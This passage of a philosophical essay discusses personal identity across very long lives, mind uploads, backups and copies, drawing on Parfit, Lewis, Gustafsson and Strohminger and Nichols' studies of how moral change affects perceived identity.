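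Many readers will want the wife to keep her promise, perhaps partly because they prefer the young man's politics. Suppose he had believed at twenty-five that nobles must never give up their land, and sympathised with the peasants by fifty. The promise would be just as solemn and the connections just as weak, but we might now hope she would break it. The woman born in 1526 resembles this second nobleman. If at thirty she had made her friends promise to hold her to Queen Mary's policy on heretics, few people today would want them to do so.

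Ruth at thirty could want animals to be safe in 500 years whether or not she will still be the same person then, just as people leave money to causes that will outlast them. The goal-preservation argument therefore works even if Lewis is right. But a wish about the future doesn't by itself give her authority over the person who will live then.

A will may be a useful comparison, since it can direct what happens to a dead person's property, within limits, but can't dictate what the heirs believe. Similarly, Tom at sixty could reasonably put his savings into a trust for his forest and forbid every later Tom to spend them. He seems to have a weaker claim to stop those later Toms from losing interest in forests, and that claim weakens further as the connections between him and them fade. Pettigrew's method of weighing a person's selves would also give Tom at sixty some say, but wouldn't determine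 how much.

Obligations to other people shouldn't fade so easily. Parfit thought that a person's responsibility for an old crime might decline as their connections to their earlier self weaken. Tom, an upload, could exploit that by committing a fraud on Monday, deleting his greed and all memory of the crime on Tuesday, and then claiming that hardly anything connected him to the criminal. A court would have good reason to rely on continuity instead, at least when the defendant had cut the connections himself.

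### Which changes other people notice

Psychologists have tested which changes make people say that somebody is no longer the same person. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies with American participants. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who receives a partial brain transplant after a car crash, and rated their agreement that he was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when the operation left his mind unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

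Another 209 people rated pills that would each permanently remove one trait, and 79 people imagined meeting a friend they hadn't seen for forty years. The table shows how much they thought different kinds of change would alter the person, from 0% (not at all) to 100% (completely).

| What has changed | After a pill | In a friend after forty years |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
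| Basic thinking skills | Not included | 38% |
| Memory | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

The remaining studies used supernatural stories. When 318 people imagined a soul moving into a new body, they thought it was more likely to keep its moral traits than its memories or preferences. When 118 people imagined a reincarnation that preserved someone's true self, they chose honesty in 89% of the comparisons that included it, and intelligence in 38%. These patterns were the same whether or not people believed in souls or reincarnation.

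If the same pattern holds for Tom and Ruth, people would think that losing her concern for animals changed Ruth more than losing his love of leisure changed Tom. Both are terminal values, but only Ruth's is a moral one.

Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, found a similar pattern among people who had watched someone change. They surveyed 248 volunteers from online support groups, most of them married to or living with the patient they described. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the patient was completely the same person underneath, ratings averaged 3.0 for the 76 patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, 3.4 for the 114 with Alzheimer's disease, and 4.2 for the 58 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The three diseases had similar effects on patients' ability to manage daily life, so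 the differences in ratings don't just reflect how disabled the patients were.

The researchers then estimated the effect of each symptom while allowing for the others. When a patient's moral change was one standard deviation greater, the perceived change in identity was 0.73 standard deviations greater. Language problems had a much smaller effect, 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect. However, the same relatives rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, and only once. A husband who felt that he had lost his wife might describe her as less kind for that reason.

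The direction of a moral change seems to matter as well. In the study of the old friend, seven changes for the worse, such as becoming cruel or selfish, average 65%, while six changes for the better, such as becoming honest or generous, average 59%. The difference is modest, and the lists aren't exact opposites, but the result fits experiments that Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe, in which adults thought that another person's true self was morally good. If we believe that people are good deep down, we will tend to think that a man loses himself when he becomes cruel but gets closer to who he really is when he becomes kind.

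Even moral improvement can make someone seem less like the same person. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change, for better or worse, disrupted perceived identity more than memory loss did. It also reports that people with more psychopathic traits gave morality less weight in these judgments, and sometimes no extra weight.

None of this settles whether a person has survived. Strohminger and Nichols say they are describing what people believe about identity, not what it is. A wife who says her husband has become a different person may still visit him every day as his wife. Even when Jim had lost his whole conscience, the average answer was less than one point past neutral. The judgements also seem to depend on who is judging, but whether a person has survived can't depend on that. A Catholic in 1556 would have thought the woman was losing her true self if she gave up her faith,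 while a Protestant might have thought she was finding it.

People may judge this way because they think of many things as having a hidden essence. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* notes that they also see a wide range of non-human things as essentially good. Belief in a good true self appears even among Tibetan Buddhists, who explicitly deny that the self exists. The studies help predict whom Tom's friends would still recognise and love. His friends might readily let him edit his memory but be horrified if he changed his conscience, even if a philosopher told them that both edits left him equally continuous.

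### A long life, a reset and two copies

Suppose the woman reaches 500 after changing slowly the whole time. If continuity is enough, she is the same person and still owns what she bought at thirty. The loss of connections matters more to how much say she should have at thirty over her later values. At that age, she knew almost nothing about the hopes, friends and beliefs she would have at 500. She could reasonably warn her later self about dangers she understood, but a veto over everything afterwards would be much harder to justify.

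A reset raises different problems because it breaks the chain. Suppose Tom lives to 110, and his friends then replace him with a copy they saved when he was sixty. The restored man continues the life of Tom at sixty, but not that of Tom at 110, because he keeps nothing from the last fifty years. Gustafsson's *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* discusses a smaller case, invented by Parfit. You take a sleeping pill, stay awake for an hour, and wake the next morning with no memory of the last half-hour. During that half-hour, no chain of memories runs forward from you to the person who will wake up. Yet it would be far worse to learn that the pill was poison and that nobody would wake up.

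The example suggests that losing a short stretch of memory isn't like dying. We could explain this by letting the chain of psychological links run back to the time before the pill and then forward to the next morning. But Gustafsson points out that the same rule would link two people who had split from one original, giving each a reason for special concern about the other, however long they had lived apart. He finds this implausible, so he concludes that psychological links aren't enough and a brain has to carry them over time. The man who took the pill wakes up with the same brain, but Tom has no brain, so on Gustafsson's view a saved file can't give him what that man has. On his view, the original upload may also have failed to preserve what mattered.

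Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, argues that a backup can satisfy one form of the wish to survive. He discusses a kind of insurance from a science fiction novel, in which technicians record your mind from time to time and play the latest recording into a new body if you die. He treats this case as two people who share a life until the recording, after which one dies and the other lives on. Before the recording, they share every thought, so neither can wish for their own survival in particular. They can wish that at least one of them survives, which the insurance grants, or that both survive, which it does not.

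Parfit had objected that when one of the two dies, the wrong person survives. The one who died wanted to live, and someone else's survival doesn't give him that. Lewis replied that before the split, the one who died couldn't have had a wish about himself that wasn't also a wish about the other. This reply is much less comforting after the split, because Tom at 110 has had fifty years of thoughts that the saved copy never had, and he can want his own life to continue.

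This may explain why a short-lived copy of Tom who accepts deletion on Monday might ask on Friday for another month, even if his values haven't drifted. On Monday morning, before anyone copied him, he could be satisfied if any version of himself survived. By Friday he has a week of his own that nobody else will remember, so he has more to lose. Still, deletion would erase only that week, and a copy that shares almost everything else about him will start work on Monday. If the sleeping pill is a fair comparison, that is much less bad than an ordinary death, though Gustafsson would disagree.

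Finally, suppose technicians make two copies of Tom at sixty and let them live apart for 200 years. Each has an unbroken chain back to him, but they can't both be identical to him, because they aren't identical to each other. Many philosophers therefore say that neither copy is Tom. On that view, if someone had deleted one copy a second after the split, the other would have been Tom, even though nothing about that remaining copy would have been different. Lewis would say that at least two people existed from the start and shared Tom's first sixty years. He would count even more people if the copies' connections faded as Methuselah's did.

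The copies have no special reason to care about each other's pleasures and pains, beyond any affection they feel. At the illustrative rate, each would keep about 6% of his direct links to the Tom of sixty. If one had kept 20% and the other 2%, the first would be a better guide to what that Tom would have wanted, and a trustee could reasonably consult him about the forest. But that wouldn't give him a better claim to things only one person can have. Both copies might remember buying the same house and marrying the same woman. She might prefer the one who had become kinder, even if he had kept fewer of Tom's memories.
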